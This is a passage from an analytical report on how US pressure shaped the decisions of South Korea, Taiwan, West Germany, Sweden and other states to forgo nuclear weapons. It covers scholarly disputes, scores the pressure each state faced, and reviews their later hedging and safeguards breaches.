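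Scholars also dispute how much West Germany wanted nuclear weapons in the first place. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* previews research arguing that scholars have exaggerated the country's willingness to acquire the bomb. In this view, they report only the evidence that fits, treat joint projects with allies as signs of an independent ambition, and combine plausible intentions from the 1950s with a nuclear industry that emerged a decade later. If so, West Germany is a weaker test of coercion than Gerzhoy supposed, because a government that barely wanted a bomb needed little pressure to forgo it.

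### What the critics say

Miller raised two problems with the theory itself, starting with the question of what an assurance has to contain. Gerzhoy's article initially suggests that troops and consultation on military strategy are enough, but in the West German history the loss of the Multilateral Force did serious damage while American troops were still in place. Unless the theory specifies in advance what promise is sufficient, its defenders can explain any failure by saying the promise was too small.

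Miller also asked why allies fail to see the coercion coming. A government that knows its protector will threaten to leave should not start a weapons programme. One that does so anyway may be gambling on secrecy or may want the programme as a bargaining chip. Miller's own suggestion was that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s, so Bonn may not have expected such harsh treatment.

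Lanoszka raises a more basic objection. He questions how a threat of abandonment can stop an ally from seeking a bomb if fear of abandonment is what makes it want one. He also doubts that such threats are believable. An alliance treaty is hard to end. For example, about a decade passed between President Nixon's overtures to China and the end of the American treaty with Taiwan. Carrying out the threat would also frighten other allies and might tempt the adversary to attack.

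The paradox is not fatal to Gerzhoy's argument, because the fear and the threat can concern different things. Suppose a government puts the chance of abandonment at p if it gives up its weapons work and at q if it carries on. If protection is worth V to it and the weapons work is worth B, it will give way when

(q − p) × V > B.

A protector's threat raises the chance an ally expects of being abandoned if it continues its weapons program, and a promise of protection lowers the chance it expects if it stops. The difference matters more to an ally that depends heavily on that protection. If a government puts the chance of abandonment at 20 percent if it stops and 80 percent if it continues, it stands to lose a lot by continuing. If it thinks the chance is already 70 percent even if it stops, the same threat barely matters. General doubt about the protector raises both chances and also makes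 the bomb more valuable as insurance. So a threat of abandonment can work on an ally that still has some faith in its protector, and Lanoszka's objection holds for one that has lost that faith.

Taiwan may have been such an ally. In Saunders and colleagues' discussion of Miller's book, Julia Macdonald suggests that Taipei may have believed American threats but continued its nuclear program anyway, because it feared the United States would abandon it whether or not it complied.

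Lanoszka also concludes that American coercion of allies did less to prevent proliferation than analysts assume. He argues that deterring an ally from starting a programme is easier than making it stop one. South Korea is the standard example of successful coercion, but he considers it an easy target because its programme was primitive. It also continued to breach safeguards into the early 1980s. Taiwan evaded many American attempts to shut its programme down. Washington could not easily threaten West Germany with troop withdrawals because it needed those troops in Europe to deter the Soviet Union, and the country's growing wealth made it less sensitive to economic pressure. He thinks domestic politics better explains Bonn's decisions on the treaty.

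This argument concerns how well coercion worked, and mostly covers threats to withdraw military support. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological leverage is a protector's best tool, and he credits South Korea's non-military dependence on the United States with helping to end its weapons programme. Under the definition above, a threat to cut off loans or reactor fuel counts as coercion just as a threat to withdraw troops does. His evidence therefore leaves South Korea and Taiwan in the coerced group, although it casts doubt on how much their governments gave up.

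### Pressure that nobody has to voice

A government may also renounce nuclear weapons because it expects punishment, even if no one has threatened it. Miller developed this argument in a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, and at greater length in his 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*.

Miller argues that the sanctions the United States has imposed on nuclear programmes are a misleading sample, because they are the ones most likely to fail. By his count, they succeeded in only three of the 22 cases in which the programme was already under way. In his view, leaders who depend heavily on the United States and expect sanctions will not start a programme, so Washington never has to impose any. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that depend less on the United States or want the bomb badly enough to accept sanctions.

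This hidden effect exists only if the state depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops and the threat of sanctions is credible. Miller argues that the threat became credible in the second half of the 1970s, after Congress had passed laws requiring the government to cut off support to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before then. Miller argues that they misjudged the risk, which is why sanctions worked on them but failed almost everywhere else.

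Civilian nuclear power strengthens the effect. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it makes a parallel weapons programme easier for outsiders to detect and sanctions more damaging. A country with many reactors has a lot to lose if its foreign suppliers stop deliveries.

Miller also finds statistical evidence that dependence on the United States reduces the odds that a state will pursue nuclear weapons in the period after 1976, even when he accounts for NPT membership. He says no state firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s. Taiwan complicates this claim because Lanoszka lists weapons activity there again in 1987 and 1988, although Miller could reply that Taiwan was resuming an old programme and no longer had an American defence treaty.

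Other explanations are hard to rule out. Matthew Fuhrmann, another roundtable contributor, points out that the NPT entered into force only six years before Miller's dividing line, so the effects attributed to American laws in the model may belong to the treaty. Miller replies that the treaty was evidently not enough on its own, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. Macdonald notes that the main suppliers of nuclear equipment also began to coordinate their export controls in the mid-1970s. Miller answers that such controls should have restrained all states, but the states that stopped starting programmes were those aligned with Washington.

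Lanoszka questions whether the warning reached other governments, since the United States acted against South Korea and Taiwan quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Jayita Sarkar, also in the roundtable, adds that Washington made many exceptions, most strikingly for Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven and that he has little direct evidence of what the target governments were thinking. The lack of evidence is the more serious problem for his theory, because a government that never wanted a bomb looks the same from outside as one that was afraid to seek one, unless its papers show officials weighing the penalty.

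If Miller is right, a renunciation that looks voluntary may be a response to pressure. His dates limit how far this applies to the nine states, because fear of the sanctions laws cannot explain decisions taken before the laws existed. Seven of the nine had ratified the NPT before 1976, and Sweden, Switzerland and Australia had all ended their interest in weapons by 1973. That fear could help explain why these states did not reverse their decisions, and this applies to low-pressure states as well as to South Korea and West Germany. The effect may not be permanent. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American non-proliferation policy is losing force as the balance of power shifts and American politics becomes more polarised.

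### Taiwan, Sweden and the word "voluntary"

Taiwan's case shows why coercion should be assessed separately for joining the NPT and for stopping weapons work. The United States threatened Taiwan over its weapons project years after it had ratified the treaty, so Taiwan's rollback was coerced but its adherence was not.

Sweden is hard to classify because its civilian reactors relied on American enriched uranium and technology, which Washington supplied for peaceful use only. A Swedish bomb would have put those supplies at risk, and Swedish officials could see that without being told. No American ultimatum is known, however. If dependence alone counted as coercion, nearly every state that bought foreign reactor fuel would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish South Korea from Canada. Dependence becomes coercion when the stronger state uses it to make a demand.

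The 2006 rollback study led by Hersman and Peters called the South Korean and Taiwanese cases voluntary, yet found that foreign pressure had been overwhelmingly important in both. These findings are compatible because coercion by conditional threat still leaves the target a choice. But the label "voluntary" does not distinguish governments that decided under threat from those that decided without it, and that distinction matters for later hedging.

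### A scale of pressure

Pressure comes in degrees, so the nine states are easier to compare on a scale than in two groups, coerced and voluntary. Each state's grade measures how much pressure its government was under, whether or not that pressure caused its decision.

- **0:** No known pressure beyond general encouragement to join the treaty, and no national weapons effort to press against.
- **1:** The government was considering or working on weapons and depended on a stronger state for protection, fuel or arms, but no threat is known.
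- **2:** A stronger state pressed or bargained for restraint without a known penalty for refusal.
- **3:** A stronger state made a conditional threat.
- **4:** A stronger state made a conditional threat and then enforced its terms, for example by having facilities dismantled.

Supplier refusals and reassurance change a state's grade only if they come with a demand or a threat. A dash means the state had no known national weapons programme to give up.

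| State | Joining the NPT | Ending weapons work | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1 | 4 | How far it complied; Lanoszka stresses evasion |
| South Korea | 2 | 3 | Whether threats preceded ratification, which would make the first grade 3 |
| West Germany | 3 | – | Gerzhoy considers coercion decisive; Lanoszka gives more weight to domestic politics |
| Japan | 2 | – | How hard Washington pressed |
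| Australia | 1 | 1 | Little |
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | Whether fear of losing American supplies influenced the decision |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | Whether dependence on foreign suppliers mattered |
| Netherlands | 0 | – | Little |
| Canada | 0 | – | Little |

The evidence for Japan's grade is thin. Lanoszka writes that the Ford administration did not push Japan as hard as it could have for clear non-proliferation pledges, and that Japan ratified the NPT because of domestic politics and a safeguards agreement it secured. Australia ended its weapons effort when the Labor Party came to power.

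A state counts as coerced if it scores 3 or 4 in either column, as South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany do. West Germany's place in the group is the least certain, because several years and a change of government separate the American threats from its signature. Without it, the group would contain only two East Asian states that faced similar threats and had similar doubts about their protector, and the effects of pressure would be almost impossible to distinguish from those of insecurity.

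## What South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany did after American pressure

South Korea had little to dismantle when the United States moved against its weapons programme in 1975, because it had not yet bought the main parts. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a two-stage plan, based on a Korean magazine's account of participants' memoirs. The government would first buy heavy-water reactors from Canada, including a research reactor well suited to making weapon-grade plutonium, and then turn to the French company Saint-Gobain for the means to extract the plutonium. Meanwhile, a secret group at the Agency for Defense Development, a state weapons laboratory, worked on warheads and missiles under the name Project 890.

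### South Korea cancels the French plant

Washington broke up South Korea's purchase of a French plutonium-separation plant. Burr (2017) summarises the American diplomatic record in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection from the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. In the late summer of 1975 Ambassador Richard Sneider asked Seoul to cancel the plant, with authority to warn that Congress would otherwise refuse loans for its power reactors. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused, saying that the plant was for study and research and that Japan, which had not yet ratified the NPT, was doing the same thing. Sneider replied that Seoul was putting the American loan for its next reactor at risk. American officials had calculated that the plant could separate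 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year if it ran without interruption, two and a half times the IAEA's threshold quantity.

Lho refused again that autumn. President Park Chung-hee ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 in December, according to Hayes and Moon (2011), whose *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* draws mainly on a CIA report of June 1978. By then American officials had told Park's ministers that the programme endangered the alliance. According to *Strategic Triggers for a Nuclearised Republic of Korea and Australian Policy Options*, from the Australian defence website The Forge, Washington also threatened to suspend military aid while promising nuclear protection. Burr's account of the 1975 documents includes threats about loans but none about troops. Hersman and Peters do report a threat to withdraw troops, and the documents cannot rule it out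 because part of the record of the American defence secretary's talk with Park in August 1975 was still classified in 2017.

Canada influenced South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 more than the United States did. It made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor, and a Canadian diplomat told the American embassy that Park had decided to ratify largely for that reason. This report counts a condition attached to a new sale as an offer, so the evidence supports treating South Korea's entry into the treaty as pressed but not coerced.

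Seoul also accepted that it needed American consent to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors, and it limited the range of its missiles to 180 kilometres. A new fuel institute could test spent fuel rods but not reprocess them. Nearly all of these concessions were promises about future conduct. Project 890's warhead team of about fifty people lost its assignment, but the researchers kept their jobs and their knowledge.

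South Korea also had reasons besides American pressure to stop. CIA analysts thought Park gave way partly because squabbling and technical incompetence had hurt the team's work, and because he had no immediate need for a bomb. Two National Security Council aides had warned in July 1975 that blocking the French sale would leave the "basic incentives" for a Korean weapon untouched.

### Seoul's partial revival under Carter

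Those incentives grew in January 1977. Within a week of taking office, President Carter ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and he also meant to withdraw the ground troops. That May, Korean officials and newspapers began to talk openly about acquiring a bomb. CIA analysts thought this was meant to reassure the public and make Washington reconsider the withdrawal, and they saw no sign that the government was debating whether to acquire one. According to Lanoszka, a Korean scientist suggested to the American ambassador in mid-1977 that the United States could solve the problem by giving South Korea the same nuclear protection it gave Japan. South Korea already had that protection, and American nuclear weapons were stationed there. The ambassador complained to Washington about ignorance at very senior levels of the Korean government.

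Accounts conflict over what the government did in private. Hersman and Peters write that Seoul restarted its weapons design work after Carter's announcement and began developing its own reprocessing and enrichment. They say the work slowed in 1978 once Carter said the troops would stay. But in June 1978 the CIA reported that a careful search had found no evidence of current design work, of attempts to acquire reprocessing or enrichment, or of a stockpile of fissile material.

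The CIA's finding deserves more weight because its analysts were describing the present and the agency had sources close to the programme. A CIA officer, Richard Lawless, had uncovered it in early 1975, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017). The agency could still have missed a small design group, as it had for several years before Lawless's discovery. There is better evidence of related work. In September 1977 the government let its engineers resume work on extending a missile's range. Former warhead designers were studying high explosives, which the CIA noted would be useful if a weapons programme resumed. South Korea had also bought lasers that could separate uranium isotopes, and had shown no interest in the methods normally used for commercial enrichment.

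This activity is close to a textbook case of hedging. According to the CIA report, Korean planners thought they should keep doing certain work while yielding to the United States on what they worked on. Some senior officials did not support this but tolerated it because, in the analysts' words, it "keeps Seoul's options open without translating into any kind of commitment". It meets the third yardstick, official interest, better than anything else South Korea did after 1976. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from American sources. Burr notes that Korean records of Park's decisions may not exist, and that nobody is sure what happened to his papers after his assassination in October 1979. Korean researchers have therefore relied largely on interviews with former officials.

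Carter abandoned the withdrawal in 1979, after removing about 1,500 troops. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, dates the end of the official weapons programme to that reversal. This fits Hersman and Peters's account better than the CIA's. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 through a coup and bloodshed, needed American recognition for his government. In 1981 he scrapped what was left of the weapons and missile programmes and cut back the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, the main civilian nuclear laboratory.

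### Milligrams and missing reports

South Korea's best-documented breach is the experiments it hid from inspectors, which used tiny quantities of nuclear material. The IAEA's director general reported the quantities to the agency's board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), after several inspection visits.

| Date | Experiment | Starting material | Result |
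|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | Chemical enrichment, aiming at 3 percent | 700 g of natural uranium oxide | 0.72 percent uranium-235, barely above the natural level |
| 1981–82 | Plutonium separation | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, irradiated for 82 days | About 0.7 g of plutonium produced; Seoul estimated that under 40 mg reached the final solution |
| 2000 | Laser enrichment | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg of enriched uranium, at an average of 10.2 percent and a peak of 77 percent |

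The 77 percent enrichment figure is close to weapons grade and has attracted the most attention, but it was only a peak. The laser experiments produced about 20 milligrams of uranium-235 in total, less than a millionth of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. The plutonium in the irradiated fuel was about 98 percent plutonium-239, which is excellent quality for weapons, but the scientists made less than 1/11,000 of the agency's 8-kilogram plutonium threshold.

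South Korea's false reports are a stronger reason for suspicion than the quantities of material. In May 1982 it told the IAEA that the irradiated fuel was still in the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 it wrote the fuel off as material that had never been irradiated. During the 1980s it also made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal without declaring it, and used some of it in the laser experiments eighteen years after the plutonium work.

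Inspectors found the first trace of the plutonium experiment in November 1997, in samples from the Seoul reactor site that contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The sampling method was new to the agency, so it treated the result cautiously. South Korea acknowledged no plutonium work when the agency raised the matter in 1999, and admitted the experiment only in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding. It refused requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and maintained that the laser research used no nuclear material. It disclosed the enrichment in August 2004, in its first declaration under a stricter inspection agreement that had come into force in February.

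The South Korean government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. About fourteen people worked on the laser experiments, which only the president of the nuclear institute had authorised. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, published by the Nautilus Institute, reports that the project was originally meant to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and that the nuclear institute did not tell its own ministry about the uranium until late June 2004. That would explain why the government misinformed inspectors about the lasers, but not why anybody refused them entry. In its conclusion, published that November, the IAEA's board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, noted that the quantities were not significant, and found no sign that the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004).

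The dates support the view that these were scientists' projects rather than a state hedge. The plutonium experiment took place in 1982, after Chun had ended the weapons programme and President Reagan had reaffirmed the American commitment. The laser experiments followed in 2000, when relations with Washington gave Seoul no obvious cause for alarm. Only the chemical enrichment experiment might belong to the earlier hedge, because it began in 1979, when Park was still in power and Carter was changing his mind. South Korea scores high on covert work throughout, but most evidence of official interest comes from before 1981.

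### Taiwan gives up its equipment and tries again

Taiwan had working nuclear equipment for the United States to remove. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which shared its site and security with a military laboratory, ran a Canadian heavy-water reactor and had a "hot laboratory", a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

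The Taiwanese government promised several times to stop. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) uses another set of declassified cables to document the exchanges. The foreign minister said in 1973 that Taiwan had dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant. In September 1976, when American diplomats presented evidence of new efforts, the government promised to give up all reprocessing activities. By January 1977 the institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. An inspector also discovered an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover, though nobody found that fuel was missing.

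In March 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, end all fuel-cycle work, hand over its plutonium and place all current and future nuclear sites under its cooperation agreement with Washington, which allowed only civilian use. Taiwan also had to avoid any work that the United States judged useful for a bomb. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted. The institute closed its hot laboratory and shut down the reactor, claiming routine maintenance because only a few of its managers knew the truth. In late 1977 the United States set conditions for restarting the reactor, including control over the spent fuel and eventual conversion to a less risky fuel. The reactor restarted in 1978.

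American teams returned regularly to check, but in the summer of 1978 they began to suspect that the military laboratory was secretly enriching uranium. Chiang, now president, wrote that his government had no intention whatsoever of developing a nuclear weapon, and complained that the United States treated Taiwan in a way few other countries would tolerate. American officials concluded at about that time that there was no evidence of a weapons programme, although some of the institute's research needed watching. At a defence symposium soon after Washington announced that it would recognise Beijing, one senior Taiwanese official argued that Taiwan need not strictly keep its promise, but others strongly disagreed.

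The sources conflict on how much plutonium Taiwan had separated. Hersman and Peters give 30 kilograms by 1978, enough for several weapons. But they write that as late as 1988 Taiwan had not separated enough for a single weapon core, and Burr reports that it had not separated any when Americans visited the site that year. The 30 kilograms may have still been inside spent fuel, where it was unusable without reprocessing. If so, the 1977 settlement stopped Taiwan before the most dangerous step.

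Taiwan resumed weapons work in the 1980s, but outsiders know much less about this revival than about the 1970s program. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, disappeared with his family while on holiday. American officials then visited the institute and found a new hot cell, a shielded chamber that could be used to separate plutonium. Hersman and Peters describe new enrichment facilities, begun in 1987, and write that American intelligence officers thought Taiwan was one to two years from a weapon. A senior Taiwanese military official later claimed that Taiwan had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction at about this time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) describes weapons work continuing through the 1980s. Much of this detail comes from people with knowledge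 of the events, because Washington had not released the main documents when Burr wrote in 2007.

The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell, close the reactor for good and renounce weapons research in writing. Chiang died that month, January 1988, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, agreed. In 1995, after China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, Lee told the National Assembly that the country should study the nuclear question again, but within days he said it would definitely not build a weapon. There has been no public evidence of weapons work since then.

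Taiwan's record after giving up its programme depends on whether the programme is judged to have ended with the 1977 shutdown or the 1988 one. Counting from 1977 includes the covert work of the 1980s, the most serious by any of the three coerced states. That work went beyond hedging if Taiwan really was a year or two from a bomb, and Narang's label of hiding fits it better. Counting from 1988 leaves only one remark that a president soon withdrew. A test of coercion should count from 1977, when Taiwan gave in to the threats. Counting from 1988 would leave out a relapse simply because the United States later stopped it as well.

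### Dismantling compared with pledges

Taiwan relapsed further than South Korea even though it had lost more equipment. Hersman and Peters found a deeper loss of capability in Taiwan and saw South Korea's rollback as mainly a change of intent. This may suggest that a government will try to rebuild what it has lost if its intentions stay the same, and that changing its intentions has a more lasting effect.

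The histories only partly support this reading, because the two settlements differed mainly in what each country had owned. France never delivered its plant to South Korea, so the United States had no plant to dismantle there. In Taiwan it could remove plutonium, close rooms and change the reactor's fuel, but it left the reactor, the staff and the neighbouring military laboratory in place. The hot cell of the 1980s would have been of little use without irradiated fuel from the reactor. The programme did not resume after Washington insisted on closing the reactor in 1988.

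South Korea's settlement depended on outside suppliers and inspectors. It could not buy a reprocessing plant, and it needed American consent to reprocess most of its spent fuel. Lanoszka noted in 2018 that South Korea's agreements with the United States still barred it from reprocessing. Such rules can control large plants, which are hard to build without foreign help, but a plutonium separation experiment in a single Seoul laboratory went undetected for fifteen years. Although the IAEA had the right to inspect the site, the Korean authorities gave it false records.

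Inspections in Taiwan were more intrusive than in South Korea. American specialists visited repeatedly, and the CIA had an informant in the institute's leadership. This may partly explain the difference in what is known about the two countries. If a South Korean deputy director had been working for the CIA in 1982, Washington might have learned of the plutonium experiment at once.

### How closely the programmes followed American policy

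The South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes both grew when the United States seemed to be leaving and shrank when it applied pressure or offered reassurance, though South Korea's followed this pattern more closely.

| Years | American policy | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–74 | Nixon Doctrine, troop cuts in Korea, opening to China | Begins weapons research; seeks a reprocessing plant | Continues the project begun after China's first test; seeks a reprocessing plant |
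| 1975–77 | Threats over loans, fuel, arms and the alliance | Cancels the French plant; suspends Project 890 | Closes the hot laboratory; stops the reactor |
| 1977–79 | Carter plans to leave Korea, then relents; Washington recognises Beijing | Resumes missile work; continues explosives research | Suspected of secret enrichment, which it denies |
| 1980–82 | Reagan reaffirms the commitment to Seoul | Scraps the remaining programme; scientists separate a little plutonium | Unclear |
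| 1987–88 | Demands a final shutdown in Taiwan | No known weapons work | Builds a hot cell, then dismantles it and closes the reactor |

Besides threatening Park, the United States gave him reasons to feel safer in 1976. In August, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the border zone, and the United States responded with warships, bombers and troops on high alert. Hayes and Moon argue that this display, together with a more aggressive American war plan, did the most to persuade Park that he could do without Project 890. He suspended it in December. Because the threats and the reassurance came in the same year, it is impossible to say which stopped the programme. The revival in 1977 is easier to interpret, because Carter was withdrawing protection and had made no new demand. It was a response to expected abandonment, as Lanoszka's theory predicts, and had little to do with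 resentment of earlier coercion.

Taiwan fits this pattern less well. It began its weapons project in 1967, while its defense treaty with the United States was secure, because it feared China's new bomb. When the United States ended the treaty in 1979, Taiwan had a stronger reason to build a weapon than at any time since China's first nuclear test in 1964. Yet an American team that visited that May found its scientists highly cooperative and saw nothing suspicious. Taiwan is not known to have resumed weapons work until years later. Losing the treaty may have made it more dependent on American goodwill, since it still needed American arms, or the work may have resumed earlier than outsiders have been able to show.

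The dates when the two programmes closed fit changes of leader at least as well as they fit American policy. Park died in 1979, and Chun closed South Korea's programme in 1981. Chiang Ching-kuo had supported a Taiwanese bomb since 1967, and Lee closed that programme soon after Chiang's death. Each new leader needed Washington's support and had not started the project himself, so it is hard to know how long either government would have complied if his predecessor had stayed in power.

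### West Germany keeps its plants in the open

In the 1960s Washington warned West Germany that Europe might have to defend itself. West Germany had no national weapons programme to close down. When it ratified the NPT in May 1975, it gave up the legal option to build nuclear weapons but kept its civilian plants and its plans for more. In June it agreed to sell Brazil power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Washington won stricter safeguards on the deal but did not stop it. That same summer, American diplomats were telling South Korea that it could not have a French plant.

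By the first measure, plants held, West Germany hedged far more than any other coerced state. In March 1970, three months after signing the NPT, it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands at Almelo to develop centrifuge enrichment together. This led to Urenco, which built its first plants in the Netherlands and England and opened one at Gronau in West Germany in 1985. The agreement prohibits the two non-nuclear partners from using the technology to make weapons, and a committee of the three governments, which must decide unanimously, supervises the collaboration. To use Gronau for a bomb, Bonn would have had to break with Britain and the Netherlands as well as with the IAEA. Joint ownership gave West Germany expertise in centrifuges but made its plant much harder to use for weapons than a purely national one.

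The country also had a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990 and separated about a tonne of plutonium, more than a hundred times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. The power companies wanted a full-size plant. When the state government of Lower Saxony declared one politically impossible in 1979, they turned to Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where construction started in 1985. The plant was to handle at least 350 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If one percent of that was plutonium, it would separate about 3.5 tonnes a year, enough for over 400 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

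Wackersdorf's most powerful political supporter was Franz Josef Strauss, the former defence minister who had fought the NPT and was now premier of Bavaria. Opponents of the plant suspected that he still wanted plutonium for a bomb. His record makes that suspicion reasonable, but no known document confirms it, and he also had ordinary reasons to want a large industrial investment in his state.

The plant's cancellation is better evidence of what the federal government wanted. In the spring of 1989, a few months after Strauss's death, one of the largest power companies arranged to have its spent fuel reprocessed in France. The builders, who had faced years of mass protests and rising costs, stopped work within weeks. The federal government accepted the decision, though it could have paid to finish the plant or found another owner if it had valued plutonium as insurance. Germany kept Gronau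 but had no working reprocessing plant after Karlsruhe closed.

No covert weapons work by West Germany after 1975 has come to light, and its nuclear sites were subject to both IAEA and EURATOM inspection. Evidence of official interest in weapons is also thin. When West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it stated that nothing in the text should hinder the development of a European Union with appropriate powers. Some readers thought this left room for a joint European nuclear force. The statement is a weak sign of hedging, because such a force would have required Britain or France to give up control of its own weapons. Narang's classification of West Germany as an insurance hedger therefore rests mostly on the country's capacity and alliance position, and the evidence after 1975 fits latency better than hedging.

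In September 1990 the two German governments and the four wartime allies signed the treaty that opened the way to reunification. In it, both German governments confirmed that they renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that a united Germany would abide by this commitment. The commitment was not entirely voluntary, since the allies would not have agreed to reunification without something like it. But it went further than West Germany's 1954 pledge, which covered only production and which Adenauer had treated as conditional. Unlike the NPT, the 1990 treaty has no withdrawal clause.

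## What Sweden, the Netherlands, Canada and Switzerland did under little pressure

The United States is not known to have threatened Sweden, the Netherlands, Canada, Switzerland or Australia over nuclear weapons, and none of the five is known to have returned to building a bomb after ratifying the NPT, as Taiwan did in the 1980s. Their records still differ considerably. The table shows their scores on the three yardsticks from ratification onwards. Before ratification, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia would score high on official interest, because each government had long considered a bomb.

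| State | Plants held | Covert or unreported work | Official interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A small plutonium laboratory, closed by 1972 | None known | None known |
| Netherlands | Commercial enrichment, shared with Britain and West Germany | None known | None known |
| Canada | None of pilot or commercial size | None known | None known |
| Australia | Laboratory enrichment research | None known | Little after 1972 |
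| Switzerland | None | A secret study committee; a uranium store outside inspection until 1981 | Persistent in the armed forces, weak among ministers |

### Sweden's "freedom of action"

Sweden did nearly all its hedging before it joined the treaty, and for about eight years this was declared government policy. The Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA) began studying the atomic bomb in August 1945. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) traces the work through the institute's declassified files. It identifies five main studies of how to make a weapon, the first in 1948 and the last in 1965, and concludes that Sweden could have started a weapons programme by 1955, two years earlier than other scholars had assumed. FOA worked closely with AB Atomenergi, the civilian nuclear energy company, because Sweden had too few physicists to staff two separate efforts.

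Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed Swedish nuclear weapons until 1954, when the Supreme Commander of the armed forces publicly called for them. The governing Social Democrats split, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had favoured a bomb, needed a compromise. FOA had drawn up two programmes, one to develop a weapon and one to study protection against nuclear attack, and in July 1958 parliament approved only the protection research. The government hedged, in the sense used here, by arguing that the technology was not yet ready for a final decision and that Sweden could therefore wait and keep its "freedom of action".

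The label "protection research" could cover a wide range of work, because protecting troops from a weapon requires studying how it works. In May 1960 the government tried to set a limit by forbidding FOA to do research aimed at producing basic technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. That summer AB Atomenergi, at FOA's request, completed studies of a Swedish plutonium factory, including detailed costs. From the 1962–63 budget year the government dropped the ban from its instructions.

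Jonter concludes that FOA overstepped the limit on a few occasions, that the government must have known, and that ministers used the term partly to escape criticism. Olof Forssberg, a senior defence ministry lawyer who investigated the affair for the government in 1987, found that FOA always obeyed its instructions. But he also wrote that preserving Sweden's freedom to make its own weapons had been an important secondary motive until 1968. They disagree about whether the scientists broke the rules, but neither doubts that the government was keeping the option open.

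### Why the heavy-water reactors could not serve both purposes

Swedish planners expected to get their plutonium from civilian heavy-water reactors. These run on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine at home, so no foreign supplier would have a right to inspect the fuel. In 1961 a military working party calculated that the Ågesta reactor near Stockholm could yield 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year from 1963, enough for two bombs, if the operators changed the fuel twice as often as normal. A larger study in 1962 preferred a second reactor, Marviken, and planned for 100 tactical weapons. It estimated the cost at 1.1 to 2 billion kronor, about 5 percent of the defence budget if spread over ten years.

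Money was therefore not the main obstacle, at least by the planners' own figures. Ågesta used 26 tonnes of American heavy water, which Sweden's 1956 cooperation agreement with the United States barred from military use. The planners knew of 50 tonnes that were free of inspection but needed another 50. They also needed a reprocessing plant, which would take about four years to build. The civilian industry had no reason to pay for one, because it could send its fuel to a plant that European governments were planning in Belgium.

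Marviken then became unusable for a bomb programme. Its engineers came to prefer American enriched uranium, which was much cheaper than Swedish natural uranium, but buying it would have given the United States a right to inspect the reactor. By 1965 the military accepted that a bomb would require a separate, purpose-built reactor. The defence staff asked to start project planning and to store heavy water and uranium oxide, so that a decision to build could take effect sooner. The government refused in its 1966 budget. It gave FOA 3 million of the 6 million kronor it had requested, and the money was for other research.

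Jonter dates the practical end of the plans to this refusal. The 1968 defence bill then stated that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT that August and ratified it on 9 January 1970. FOA's scientists had been advising the Swedish disarmament delegation in Geneva since the mid-1960s, so for a time Sweden campaigned against nuclear weapons while its officers were still asking to keep the option. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes Sweden as an international leader of the disarmament movement by then.

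Estimates of how close Sweden came to a bomb vary widely. A Swedish journalist claimed in 1985 that it had been six months from a weapon twenty years earlier. Jonter rejects this and thinks Sweden could probably have produced its first bomb within about two years of deciding to. Military planners in 1965 estimated five and a half years, which seems more realistic because Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and too little unrestricted heavy water. If they were right, Sweden was further from a bomb when it gave up the option than its reputation suggests.

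### What Sweden kept after 1970

FOA wound down the design work quickly. In 1970 it turned its nuclear chemistry department over to materials research, and by 1972 it had shut and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. The institute had used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in total, less than a tenth of the IAEA's threshold for one bomb. It still held two grams of plutonium and 20 kilograms of natural uranium until 1986, and 110 kilograms of depleted uranium until 1985. It also had a little heavy water, which was eventually poured down the drain.

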